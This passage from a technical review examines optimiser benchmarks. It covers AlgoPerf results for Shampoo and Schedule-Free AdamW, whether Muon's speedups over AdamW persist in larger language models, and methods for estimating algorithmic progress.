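| DeepSpeech (speech) | 574 | 601 | 5% | Amos |
| Molecular properties | 55 | 129 | 57% | CASPR Adaptive |
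| Translation | 642 | 690 | 7% | Schedule-Free AdamW |

The geometric mean of the eight time ratios, recalculated from the published fractions, is 0.72, which agrees with the reported figure. Both algorithms missed the target on ResNet-50, and a missed target counts as the full time limit, so that workload is a tie and pulls the mean towards no difference. Without it, Shampoo took 32% less time on average.

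Shampoo's saving ranged from 5% to 57%, so the 28% average is a poor prediction for any particular workload. Two workloads account for much of that average. On the five others that both algorithms finished, Shampoo saved an average of 19%. On translation, it took more than twice as long as Schedule-Free AdamW.

The software framework probably doesn't explain the result. Shampoo ran in PyTorch and the baseline in JAX, but when the organisers timed AdamW in both, PyTorch was on average about 2% slower on these seven workloads. PyTorch was about 10% faster on click prediction and the Vision Transformer, the two workloads where Shampoo was the fastest entry, so part of Shampoo's advantage there may come from the framework.

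The size of the gain also depends on what it is measured against. Cyclic LR, an entry from Tübingen, used the baseline's own optimiser, NAdamW, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, and took 11% less time than the baseline. Shampoo's saving falls to 19% against Cyclic LR, and to only about 2% against the externally tuned Schedule-Free AdamW, which took 26.6% less time than the baseline.

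Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that methods like Shampoo can beat Adam-like ones even when each step takes longer. The results support this when the comparison is with standard Adam and a decay schedule. They are much weaker evidence that a fast algorithm needs Shampoo's two matrices, because Schedule-Free AdamW came so close to Shampoo while treating each parameter separately.

### Averaging in place of a decay schedule

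Schedule-Free AdamW has no decay schedule, so its user doesn't have to choose the length of the run in advance. It keeps the three versions of the parameters introduced earlier. In the simplest form, with plain gradients, each step is

$$y_t = (1-\beta)\,x_t + \beta z_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\, g(y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = \frac{t}{t+1}\,x_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,z_{t+1}.$$

The base version of the weights, $z_t$, moves with a constant learning rate $\eta$. Validation uses $x_t$, the unweighted average of all the base versions so far. The gradient is computed at $y_t$, which lies between $z_t$ and $x_t$, the points where two older averaging methods compute it.

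To see why averaging can replace a schedule, write $g_s$ for the gradient used at step $s$. It affects every base version from then on, but none of the earlier ones. After $T$ steps, the average is therefore

$$x_T = z_0 - \eta\sum_{s=1}^{T}\frac{T-s+1}{T}\,g_s.$$

The first gradient gets full weight, one from halfway through gets about half, and the last gets almost none. A learning rate that decays linearly to almost zero at step $T$ would weight them the same way. The formula holds for every $T$, so whether a user stops after 10,000 steps or 50,000, the gradients are weighted as if the schedule had been set to end there. The result would not be identical to that of an ordinary run with the same schedule, which would compute its gradients at different parameter values.

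*Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) describes the same effect one step at a time. The newest gradient moves the average by an amount proportional to $1/t$, while the base version keeps taking full-size steps. For deep learning, Schedule-Free AdamW replaces the plain gradient with Adam's rescaled one and adds weight decay and warmup. Because the learning rate still warms up, "schedule-free" refers only to the absence of learning-rate decay.

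Averaging should help under self-tuning because it removes the need to choose a schedule length. An entrant with an ordinary schedule has to set its length relative to the time limit, and the same choice has to suit both a task that reaches its target early and one that needs almost all the time.

The self-tuned Schedule-Free AdamW took 7.76% less time on average than the self-tuning baseline, again counting ResNet-50 as a tie. It saved 32% on MRI reconstruction, 30% on molecular properties and 28% on the Vision Transformer, and practically tied on click prediction. It took 3% longer on Conformer, 12% longer on translation and 35% longer on DeepSpeech. With results this mixed, a different choice of workloads could easily change the average. The fault in its handling of batch normalisation may also have slowed it on some workloads.

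No other self-tuning entry came close to the baseline.

| Self-tuning entry | Score | Average time relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.8542 | 0.92 |
| NAdamW baseline | 0.8194 | 1.00 |
| NAdamW Sequential | 0.3308 | 1.92 |
| Sinv6 75 | 0.1420 | 2.58 |
| Sinv6 | 0.0903 | 2.69 |
| AdamG | 0 | 3.94 |

The two Sinv6 entries were learned optimisers, meaning their developer had trained the update rule itself on small tasks. Each reached four of the eight targets, but reached one of those four too slowly for it to count. The averages in the lower rows are rough because of missed targets.

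Later work suggests that Schedule-Free methods help most in long runs. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) adapts the approach to large language models. With 1,000 tokens of training text per parameter, the modified version reached the same loss as methods with schedules in 31% less time. With 20 to 100 tokens per parameter, it had no advantage in final loss, though users could still stop a run at any point.

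### The 2026 round

The next round had 13 entries and nine workloads, and took much less machine time. The published training curves average three studies per workload, which implies about 350 runs. If every run had used its full time limit, training would have taken about 4,300 hours on the new four-GPU server, not counting validation. The six self-tuning algorithms in the first competition took about 11,100 hours on the older machines.

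The table gives the exact scores from Kasimbeg and colleagues and the number of targets each entry reached.

| Place | Entry | Framework | Score | Targets reached (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 | PyTorch | 0.5679 | 6 |
| 2 | AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW | PyTorch | 0.5191 | 6 |
| 3 | Schedule-Free AdamW, version 1 | PyTorch | 0.4669 | 5 |
| 4 | NAdamW baseline | JAX | 0.4506 | 5 |
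| 5 | Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 | JAX | 0.4405 | 5 |
| 6 | Muon | PyTorch | 0.4231 | 4 |
| 7 | Schedule-Free AdamW, version 1 | JAX | 0.4108 | 5 |
| 8 | NAdamW, second entry | JAX | 0.3844 | 4 |
| 9 | Cautious NAdamW | JAX | 0.3143 | 4 |
| 10 | Muon | JAX | 0.2845 | 3 |
| 11 | Lion | PyTorch | 0.2783 | 4 |
| 12 | AdEMAMix | PyTorch | 0.2464 | 3 |
| 13 | Single-worker DiLoCo | JAX | 0.1302 | 2 |

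In one passage, Kasimbeg and colleagues name the JAX version of Schedule-Free AdamW as the winner, but their tables show the PyTorch version in first place and the JAX version in fifth, with five targets.

The winner's lead depends partly on its framework. The winner reached both speech targets, which the baseline missed, but only PyTorch entries reached either one, and the winner's steps on those workloads took at most a quarter as long as the baseline's. Among the JAX entries, the NAdamW baseline finished slightly ahead of Schedule-Free AdamW, which took about 3% longer on the four workloads where both reached the target.

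Among the PyTorch entries, Schedule-Free AdamW did better. It took 14% less time than the second-placed entry on the five workloads where both reached the target, but it missed the language-modelling target, which the second-placed entry reached in 38% of the time limit.

Kasimbeg and colleagues do not give average speedups for this round. Applying their method from the first competition to the published times shows that the winner and the NAdamW baseline had average times within 1% of each other. This measure penalises missed targets only weakly, and the winner earned its higher score by reaching six targets instead of five. Still, these results do not show that the winning algorithm saves a noticeable amount of time on a typical task, as someone who read only the ranking might expect.

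Tuning had a larger effect than some of the differences between optimisers. The two NAdamW entries used the same update rule in the same framework, yet their scores differed by 0.066, which is more than the gap between first and second place. Cautious NAdamW, which skips the update for any parameter whose gradient and momentum point in opposite directions, finished behind both. Its loss jumped during click prediction, and its results on DeepSpeech got worse after about four hours. Lion, which uses only the sign of its momentum and so moves every parameter by the same amount, came eleventh.

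We cannot tell from this round whether Distributed Shampoo would still win, because it was not among the 13 entries. Kasimbeg and colleagues report only self-tuning results for version 1, and in January 2026 MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* results page covered only the first competition. Muon was not in that competition, so AlgoPerf has not yet compared it with Shampoo.

### Second place under another method's name

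The second-placed entry bore the name AdEMAMix but barely used that method. AdEMAMix adds a slow average of past gradients, $m^{(2)}_t$, to AdamW's usual one:

$$m^{(2)}_t = \beta_3\, m^{(2)}_{t-1} + (1-\beta_3)\,g_t, \qquad \text{step} = \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t + \alpha_t\, m^{(2)}_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

With a $\beta_3$ of 0.9999, the slow average covers roughly the last 10,000 gradients, compared with about ten for AdamW's average. The method introduces the slow average gradually to avoid instability early in training. Its weight $\alpha_t$ rises from zero, and $\beta_3$ rises from near $\beta_1$ towards its final value.

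The entry spread this warmup over 500,000 steps, but its successful runs took between 8,371 and 112,742 steps, so the weight reached only 2% to 23% of its target value. While $\beta_3$ is still close to $\beta_1$, the two averages are nearly the same, and adding one to the other only makes the step slightly longer. The entry was therefore closest to plain AdamW on the short workloads. The slow average may have had some effect on translation, the longest run.

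The other AdEMAMix entry completed its warmup after 60% of the planned steps on each workload, so the slow average had time to work. It came twelfth. On language modelling, however, it needed 31% fewer steps than the entry that was in effect AdamW. (Kasimbeg and colleagues give that entry's time as the baseline's, but the NAdamW baseline took longer, 43% of the limit.)

The ranking doesn't show that AdEMAMix was the best alternative to Schedule-Free AdamW, because the warmup in the higher-placed entry kept it from using the slow average. The entry that did use the slow average finished ten places lower, but this doesn't show that the slow average does harm, because the two entries also differed in their other settings and the genuine AdEMAMix had seven hyperparameters to set for nine tasks at once. The genuine AdEMAMix rose to second place under the easier targets, which shows that it came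 close on several tasks where it officially failed.

The first competition's winner raises a similar problem, because Shampoo without Adam's step lengths might not have beaten AdamW. A benchmark measures only specific implementations, so researchers who want to credit a speedup to one idea have to remove that idea from the program and run the rest again. For the second-placed entry, that would mean fixing $\alpha_t$ at zero and keeping every other setting. If its times stayed the same, its speed would be due to AdamW and the choice of settings.

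## Whether optimiser speedups last in larger language models

Most of the cost of building a language model goes into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Wen and colleagues put pretraining's share at over 95% for DeepSeek-V3, so even a 1.1-times speedup would save about 9% of that large cost. Tuning several optimisers at full size is too expensive, so researchers compare them on small models and hope the gains hold in larger ones. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the speedup fell from as much as 1.4 times in small models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Other researchers think poorly chosen settings in the larger models caused this decline.

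### Eleven optimisers at four sizes

Wen and colleagues trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. All had 32 layers and differed only in width. The team measured the amount of training text by its Chinchilla ratio, where a ratio of one means 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio is named after a 2022 language model whose developers estimated that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The team tested ratios of one, two, four and eight. At a ratio of eight, the largest model was trained on 193 billion tokens.

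They compared AdamW with ten alternatives. Four of these were matrix-based (Muon, SOAP, Scion and Kron), and the other six treat each parameter separately. The tuning had three phases:

1. In six small settings, they tuned every hyperparameter of every optimiser, one at a time, and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003.
2. They worked out which hyperparameters needed new values as the model or the amount of data grew, and retuned only those in six further settings. AdamW had four (learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size), while Muon had only the learning rate.
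3. For the 1.2-billion model, they predicted the values. They fitted the curve $h(N,D)=\alpha N^{-A}D^{-B}+\beta$ to the 12 values already found for each hyperparameter $h$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens.

To check the predictions, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and a ratio of one. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They describe no such check for Muon.

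### How a gap in loss becomes a speedup

Two optimisers that read the same text end with different losses, which have to be converted into a speedup. For each model size, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's final losses,

$$\hat L_N(D) = \alpha_N D^{-B_N} + \beta_N,$$

and used it to find the number of tokens $D_{\text{AdamW}}$ at which AdamW would match the other optimiser's loss. The speedup is $D_{\text{AdamW}}/D$, where $D$ is the number of tokens the other optimiser used. If Muon reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens and the curve puts AdamW there after 13 billion, Muon's speedup is 1.3.

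Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that the loss may fall only as the 0.05th power of compute. The compute needed then grows as the 20th power of the factor by which the loss is reduced, so a 1% lower loss takes about 22% more compute. Their smallest model reached a loss of 3.236 with AdamW and 3.178 with Muon, a difference of 1.8%, which corresponds to a speedup of about 1.4 times.

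By the same rule of thumb, modest tuning errors can hide or create a speedup. In one of the small settings, Wen and colleagues lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263 by doubling the warmup and halving the batch size. This improvement is equivalent to a speedup of about 1.2 times, even though the starting values were already reasonable.

Counting tokens leaves out the time each step takes. Wen and colleagues justify this by citing earlier work in which good code kept the extra cost of matrix-based optimisers below 10%. If each step takes a fraction $c$ longer, a token speedup of $S$ becomes a real speedup of

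$$\frac{S}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 10\%$, a speedup of 1.4 falls to 1.27, and one of 1.1 disappears. The slowdowns of 2% to 4% that NVIDIA measured for Muon would reduce a speedup of 1.1 to between 1.06 and 1.08.

Muon's time overhead can be far higher with ordinary code and small models. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 18 and 34 million parameters on one GPU with the reference version of Muon. Muon's average loss over the run was 3% to 4% lower than AdamW's when both used the same amount of data. But Muon processed fewer than half as many tokens per second, so at equal training time AdamW's average loss was 3% to 7% lower. Muon's extra arithmetic should add only about 15% in the larger model, by the operation count given earlier, so most of the slowdown probably came from running many small operations inefficiently. Akhtar and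 colleagues did not isolate the cause, and they warn against applying their timings to large models.

### Smaller gains in larger models

The table gives the highest speedups over AdamW that Wen and colleagues found at each size, and how they chose the settings.

| Parameters | Speedup of the fastest optimisers | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | Up to 1.4 | Tuned |
| 300 and 520 million | About 1.3 | Tuned |
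| 1.2 billion | About 1.1 | Predicted |

Below 1.2 billion parameters, the matrix-based optimisers consistently beat the others. The methods that treat each parameter separately averaged a speedup of less than 1.2. Sophia, whose inventors had claimed a speedup of 2, gave no significant gain in models below half a billion parameters. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program did not fully shuffle the training text, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate.

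At a fixed model size, the matrix-based optimisers gained more as the amount of data grew. Muon was fastest at low Chinchilla ratios, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at a ratio of eight. At 16, SOAP beat Muon on both models tested, and even NAdamW beat Muon on the smaller one.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP were no longer significantly faster than NAdamW, which needs hardly more computation per step than AdamW. The small gain in loss also did not carry over to ten benchmarks, on which the model trained with AdamW at a ratio of eight averaged 67.15% and the one trained with Muon averaged 66.98%. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and a ratio of one. A model of that size is almost six times as large as their largest, so the prediction is much less certain than the measurements.

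### Checkpoints taken too early

A model saved halfway through a long run differs from the final model of a run half as long. While the learning rate is high, noise in the gradients keeps the parameters moving, which raises the loss. Decaying the learning rate at the end of the run removes much of this extra loss, but the amount removed depends on the optimiser and its settings. Wen and colleagues therefore did separate runs for each amount of data and compared only the final models.

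In their experiments, the loss curves of two optimisers could cross several times during learning-rate decay. The gap between optimisers was usually larger early in training than at the end, and sometimes the one that was ahead early finished behind. Changing only the weight decay could make a run's loss fall faster at first but level off at a higher value.

In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, a report from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with two versions of the Muon optimiser by training a model of 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. With the original version, which had no weight decay, the model learned faster at first, but some of its weights grew too large. The version with weight decay finished ahead of both the original and AdamW, so a comparison early in the run would have picked the wrong version.

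### A benchmark that put MARS ahead of Muon

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, reached a different ranking after training about 2,900 models. On a model with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS clearly outperformed all the other optimisers, including Muon. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so the two studies' results conflict only on MARS.

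Wen and colleagues mainly blame the small batches used by Semenov and colleagues, but the latter's results do not fit this explanation. In their tests on a small model, MARS did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens, improved with 131,000 and came second with 262,000. Their 720-million-parameter run used batches of about a million tokens, well within the range Wen and colleagues used. AdEMAMix led at both small and large batch sizes.

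Differences in tuning are a more plausible cause. For their larger models, Semenov and colleagues carried some learning rates over from smaller ones, which would have hurt some optimisers more than others. They also tuned near a Chinchilla ratio of one and usually reused those settings for longer runs. When they retuned a small model for a run eight times as long, SOAP and their better version of Muon came closer to AdEMAMix.

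Muon also needs a second learning rate for the embeddings, which AdamW updates. Wen and colleagues tuned the two rates separately and found this helped. Semenov and colleagues tested two versions of Muon. The original had its own learning rate for the matrices but lacked Moonshot's weight decay, while Moonshot's version had the weight decay but used a single shared learning rate. Moonshot's version was much better at every size they compared, and a version with both features might have done better still. Nobody has yet shown that such a version would overtake MARS. Showing this would require comparing them in a single program with both sets of learning rates.

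### How settings should change with width

Qiu and colleagues offer a different explanation for why speedups shrink as models grow. They argue that speedups last if researchers adjust the learning rate and weight decay correctly as the network becomes wider, and that the correct adjustment differs between optimisers.

Their learning-rate rule extends an existing method called μP, short for maximal update parameterisation. It aims for each step to change each layer's outputs by the same typical amount at any width. Take a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, where a typical input has size one. AdamW moves every parameter by about the learning rate $\eta$. These small changes line up with the inputs, so they add up to a change of about $\eta\, d_{\text{in}}$ in each output. Keeping this constant requires

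$$\eta_{\text{AdamW}} \propto \frac{1}{d_{\text{in}}}.$$

Muon's update has singular values of one, so it turns an input vector of length $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$ into a change of length at most $\eta\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$. Spread over $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, this is about $\eta\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}/d_{\text{out}}}$ for each. The rule for Muon is therefore

$$\eta_{\text{Muon}} \propto \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{in}}}}.$$

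In the hidden layers, both dimensions grow together, so Muon's learning rate should stay the same while AdamW's falls.

Qiu and colleagues found experimentally that the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the weights at each step should fall in proportion to 1/width, but they leave open why. In the common form of weight decay, that fraction is $\eta\lambda$, the learning rate times the weight-decay coefficient. With AdamW, a constant $\lambda$ satisfies this rule because the learning rate already falls with width. Muon's learning rate does not, so tripling the width while keeping $\lambda$ constant makes the decay three times too strong. Keeping $\lambda$ at its customary value therefore hurts Muon more as models grow.

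The researchers tuned each optimiser thoroughly on a model with 190 million parameters, then used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for models of up to 1.4 billion. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size. When the learning rate and weight decay were instead kept the same across sizes, the speedup vanished quickly as the models grew. Scaling both as 1/width, which suits AdamW, left Muon less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters.

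### Whether this answers the earlier result

The largest models in the two studies have the same width and depth, but their parameter counts differ because only Qiu and colleagues include the embeddings. The studies differ more in other conditions.

| Condition | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 1.2 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 to 160 | 20 |
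| Tokens per batch | Tuned, at least 400,000 | About 130,000 |
| Choice of AdamW settings at the largest size | Predicted, then checked by a full search | Scaled by the rule, then checked at half and double |
| Choice of Muon settings at the largest size | Predicted | Scaled by the rule, then checked at half and double |
| Muon's speedup at the largest size | About 1.1 | About 1.4 |

The reply therefore meets the conditions on model size but not on data, because it covers only a Chinchilla ratio of one and developers often train for much longer. The smaller batches probably do not explain the higher speedup, since matrix-based optimisers usually gain from larger batches. Neither study counts the time taken by the optimiser's own calculations.

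The AdamW baseline is another possible weakness. Qiu and colleagues checked that halving or doubling its learning rate or weight decay on the larger models did not lower the loss by more than the noise between runs. But they kept the batch size fixed, and Wen and colleagues had found that AdamW's best batch size changes with scale. A better-tuned AdamW could bring the speedup below 1.4.

It is also unclear whether poor scaling explains the decline in the first study. Wen and colleagues did not keep Muon's learning rate constant, and they chose it by search for models of up to 520 million parameters. They fixed Muon's weight decay because a single value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in all six small settings. By the rule of thumb, a loss difference of 0.0064 corresponds to about 4% of compute, much less than the drop in speedup from 1.4 to 1.1.

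Still, the speedup was about 1.3 in the largest models they tuned and fell to 1.1 at the first size where they predicted the settings instead of tuning them. They had checked those predictions for AdamW but not for Muon, so an error in Muon's settings could account for part of the drop.

The correct rule for Muon is not settled either. Zhao (2026) argues in *Towards a Principled Muon under µP* that some versions control the size of the weights and updates only near the start of training, while others need computationally intensive corrections throughout.

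### Fixing the size of the weights

The first team has since found evidence that weight decay does matter. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, replaced it with a method called Hyperball, which keeps each weight matrix at its initial size $R$:

$$W_{t+1} = R\cdot\text{Normalize}\big(W_t - \eta_t R\cdot\text{Normalize}(u_t)\big).$$

Here $u_t$ is the update from AdamW, Muon or another optimiser, and $\text{Normalize}$ divides a matrix by its length. The method relies on the normalisation layers in modern networks, which make the direction of many weight matrices matter mostly, and their size very little. A step of a given length changes the direction of a large matrix less than that of a small one, so learning slows as the weights grow. Ordinary weight decay limits this growth indirectly, and a poorly chosen $\lambda$ has much the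 same effect as a poorly chosen learning rate.

At 1.2 billion parameters and ratios from one to eight, Muon with ordinary weight decay was again about 10% faster than AdamW. With Hyperball it was 20% to 30% faster, and the gain grew with the length of training. The best learning rate also varied less across model sizes, by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2 to 4.

This supports part of Qiu and colleagues' argument and extends it to longer training, which they did not test. But Hyperball also helps Adam. In the optimiser track of the nanoGPT speedrun, Adam with Hyperball needed 4,875 steps, compared with 5,625 for an AdamW baseline. Some of the 20% to 30% therefore comes from Hyperball rather than Muon, and a comparison of Muon and Adam should use Hyperball with both. The results also do not show whether a better value of $\lambda$ would have worked as well.

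### Muon in large training runs

The strongest claim for Muon at scale is in Moonshot's 2025 report. Liu and colleagues reported that Muon matched AdamW's results with about 52% of the training compute, a speedup of about 1.9, in models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters trained at a Chinchilla ratio of one.

They gave Muon the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW, and made this work by scaling Muon's updates to match the typical size of AdamW's. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, Muon's update has $\min(m,n)$ singular values of one, so its $mn$ squared entries add up to $\min(m,n)$. Their mean is therefore $1/\max(m,n)$, which makes the root-mean-square entry $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$. Multiplying the update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ brings this to 0.2, close to the value they observed for AdamW.

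Reusing AdamW's settings should, if anything, disadvantage Muon, so it does not explain the high speedup. Wen and colleagues criticise the report for relying on manually chosen settings and intermediate checkpoints. No later study with thorough tuning has found a speedup near 1.9. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a speedup of 1.11 to 1.18.

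Liu and colleagues also used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters, about 3 billion, for each token. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, with a variant of Muon that includes a safeguard against exploding values in the attention layers.

Other developers followed. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses Muon for most of the network because it speeds up learning and makes training more stable. It keeps AdamW for the embeddings and a few other parts, and rescales Muon's updates to reuse its AdamW settings. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a refinement that treats each attention head's weights as a separate matrix, and cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as models in which this also worked better. Adoption on this scale is good evidence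 that Muon works in very large models, but it doesn't show how much faster Muon is than AdamW, because nobody trains a second full-size model with a carefully tuned AdamW for comparison.

The closest thing to such a comparison is NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), which trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, in batches of 25 million tokens. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW at the same batch size. The model trained with Muon averaged 82.5% on mathematics tests, compared with 79.7% for the one trained with AdamW, and the two tied on programming.

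Khona and colleagues also trained a model with 72 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Muon scored higher than AdamW on programming (63.5% against 59.0%) and lower on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%), but this comparison is less clear because they used batches twice as large for Muon and increased its batch size gradually. They transferred learning rates between optimisers by matching the size of the updates, as Moonshot did, instead of tuning the rate for each. Their results show that Muon keeps some advantage at these sizes, but do not establish how large it would be against a tuned AdamW.

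Muon's clearest advantage in these experiments was with very large batches. AdamW's results worsened as batch size increased, while Muon and SOAP remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Larger batches let a developer use more GPUs at once and finish training sooner, even if the total computation stays the same. This may help explain why developers choose Muon even though its measured token savings are modest.

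SOAP had to be modified to work at this scale. The standard version updates its directions only every ten steps or so, without using the newest gradient. This caused swings that eventually died down in a model with 621 million parameters, but at 8 billion parameters training diverged. After Khona and colleagues updated the directions at every step and included the newest gradient, SOAP matched Muon, and a further refinement put it slightly ahead. An optimiser can thus lose its advantage in larger models because of a flaw that does little harm in small ones.

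Step time still matters in large models. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW after equal numbers of steps on diffusion models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, and that its advantage held as the models grew. But Muon's steps took longer, and during the main part of training AdamW reached the same loss levels in less time at all four model sizes.

A lower pretraining loss also does not guarantee a better finished model. Developers usually fine-tune a language model by training it further on specific tasks. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon once the amount of pretraining data was large enough. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters.

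### An experiment that would settle the question

The most direct test would repeat the 1.2-billion-parameter runs by Wen and colleagues, but search for Muon's learning rate and weight decay at that size instead of predicting or fixing them. If the speedup rose from 1.1 to between 1.3 and 1.4, poor settings would explain most of the decline. If it stayed near 1.1 and the best values of both settings were well inside the search range, the decline would be real, at least in that set-up. At a Chinchilla ratio of one, a grid of five learning rates and five weight decays would take about 600 billion tokens, about as many as three of the team's longest runs. A few runs at a ratio of eight would then show whether the result holds for longer training.

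Repeating the test at about 7 billion parameters would be more expensive but more informative, because the two predictions differ most at that size. Wen and colleagues predict that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW, while a speedup that stays constant with size would still be about 1.4. AdamW and NAdamW would each need a separate hyperparameter search, and the experimenters should record training time as well as tokens.

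Wen and colleagues came close to testing this prediction when they trained models with 8 billion parameters on 159 billion tokens, a Chinchilla ratio of about one. Muon with Hyperball ended with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, which suggests that matrix-based optimisers can still help at that size. But the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, and only Muon used Hyperball, so the comparison does not test the prediction for ordinary Muon.

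## How algorithmic progress is estimated across the field

The best new optimisers train language models about 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole field are far larger. By one widely cited estimate, methods from a decade earlier would have needed about 22,000 times as much computation as a 2023 language model to reach the same result. Researchers produce such estimates in four main ways, which differ in what they count as progress.

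### Effective compute

Suppose an old method needs $C_{\text{old}}$ operations to reach some result and a new one needs $C_{\text{new}}$. The compute-equivalent gain of the new method is

$$g = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}},$$

and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = g \times C_{\text{physical}}.$$

If the old method takes $10^{21}$ operations and the new one takes $2.5\times10^{20}$ to get the same result, the gain is a factor of 4. A developer who uses $10^{21}$ operations with the new method has an effective compute of $4\times10^{21}$ operations, because the old method would need that many to match the result.

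Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the compute in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times as efficient. They multiplied these factors to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, a figure they describe as more speculative than the rest of their paper.

A single multiplier is accurate only if the gain is the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, instead treats the gain as a function $f(C)$, defined so that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old one with compute $C$. If $f$ is constant, one experiment of any size is enough to measure the gain. If $f$ rises with $C$, a quoted gain means little unless the amount of compute is also given.

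### The compute needed to match an old result

The simplest method is to pick an earlier result and measure how little computation newer methods need to reproduce it. Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. They trained newer networks until each reached the same accuracy, then calculated the computation used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed.

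EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so training it took 44 times less compute. This corresponds to halving the compute every 16 months. Over the same period, the long-running trend in computer chips known as Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

Hernandez and Brown used momentum SGD in their own runs and credit the gain mostly to the newer networks, which had sparser connections, batch normalisation, shortcut connections and better-chosen sizes. Tuning also affected the result. At first, many of the newer networks reached the target on exactly the 31st pass through the training data, just after the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. A smoother schedule often made them look two to four times as efficient. AlexNet kept its original stepped schedule, so part of the 44-fold gain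 may come from a less carefully tuned baseline. AlexNet also came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

The choice of target matters even more. Old methods can reach an easy target with more compute, so the new ones look only moderately better. For a hard target, the old methods might need practically unlimited compute. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated from their statistical model that the halving time falls from 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% to 0.7 months for 88%. Hernandez and Brown found almost the same rate when they changed the target from AlexNet's accuracy to ResNet-50's, but in machine translation they found a 61-fold gain in three years.

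A recent version of this method produces much higher rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) takes a series of capability levels and tracks how the least compute any model had used to reach each one fell over time. It estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, including improvements in post-training (the further training that turns a pretrained model into a finished product).

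A LessWrong reader replied to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that its result depends on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less compute. The reader expected that excluding these two models would lower the estimated rate to about that of earlier studies. The higher figure may still be right for estimating how soon others can match a new model with little compute, but it is a poor measure of how fast the best methods improve.

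### Regressions over published models

Another approach uses results that developers have already published, so nobody has to retrain old networks. Erdil and Besiroglu collected the accuracy, training compute, number of training images and year of 124 ImageNet classifiers. They modelled accuracy $P$ as the product of one term for compute and one for data:

$$P=\sigma(c)\,\sigma(d),\qquad c=\alpha_1+\alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-2012)+\alpha_{\text{comp}}\ln C,$$

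$$d=\beta_1+\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-2012)+\beta_{\text{data}}\ln D.$$

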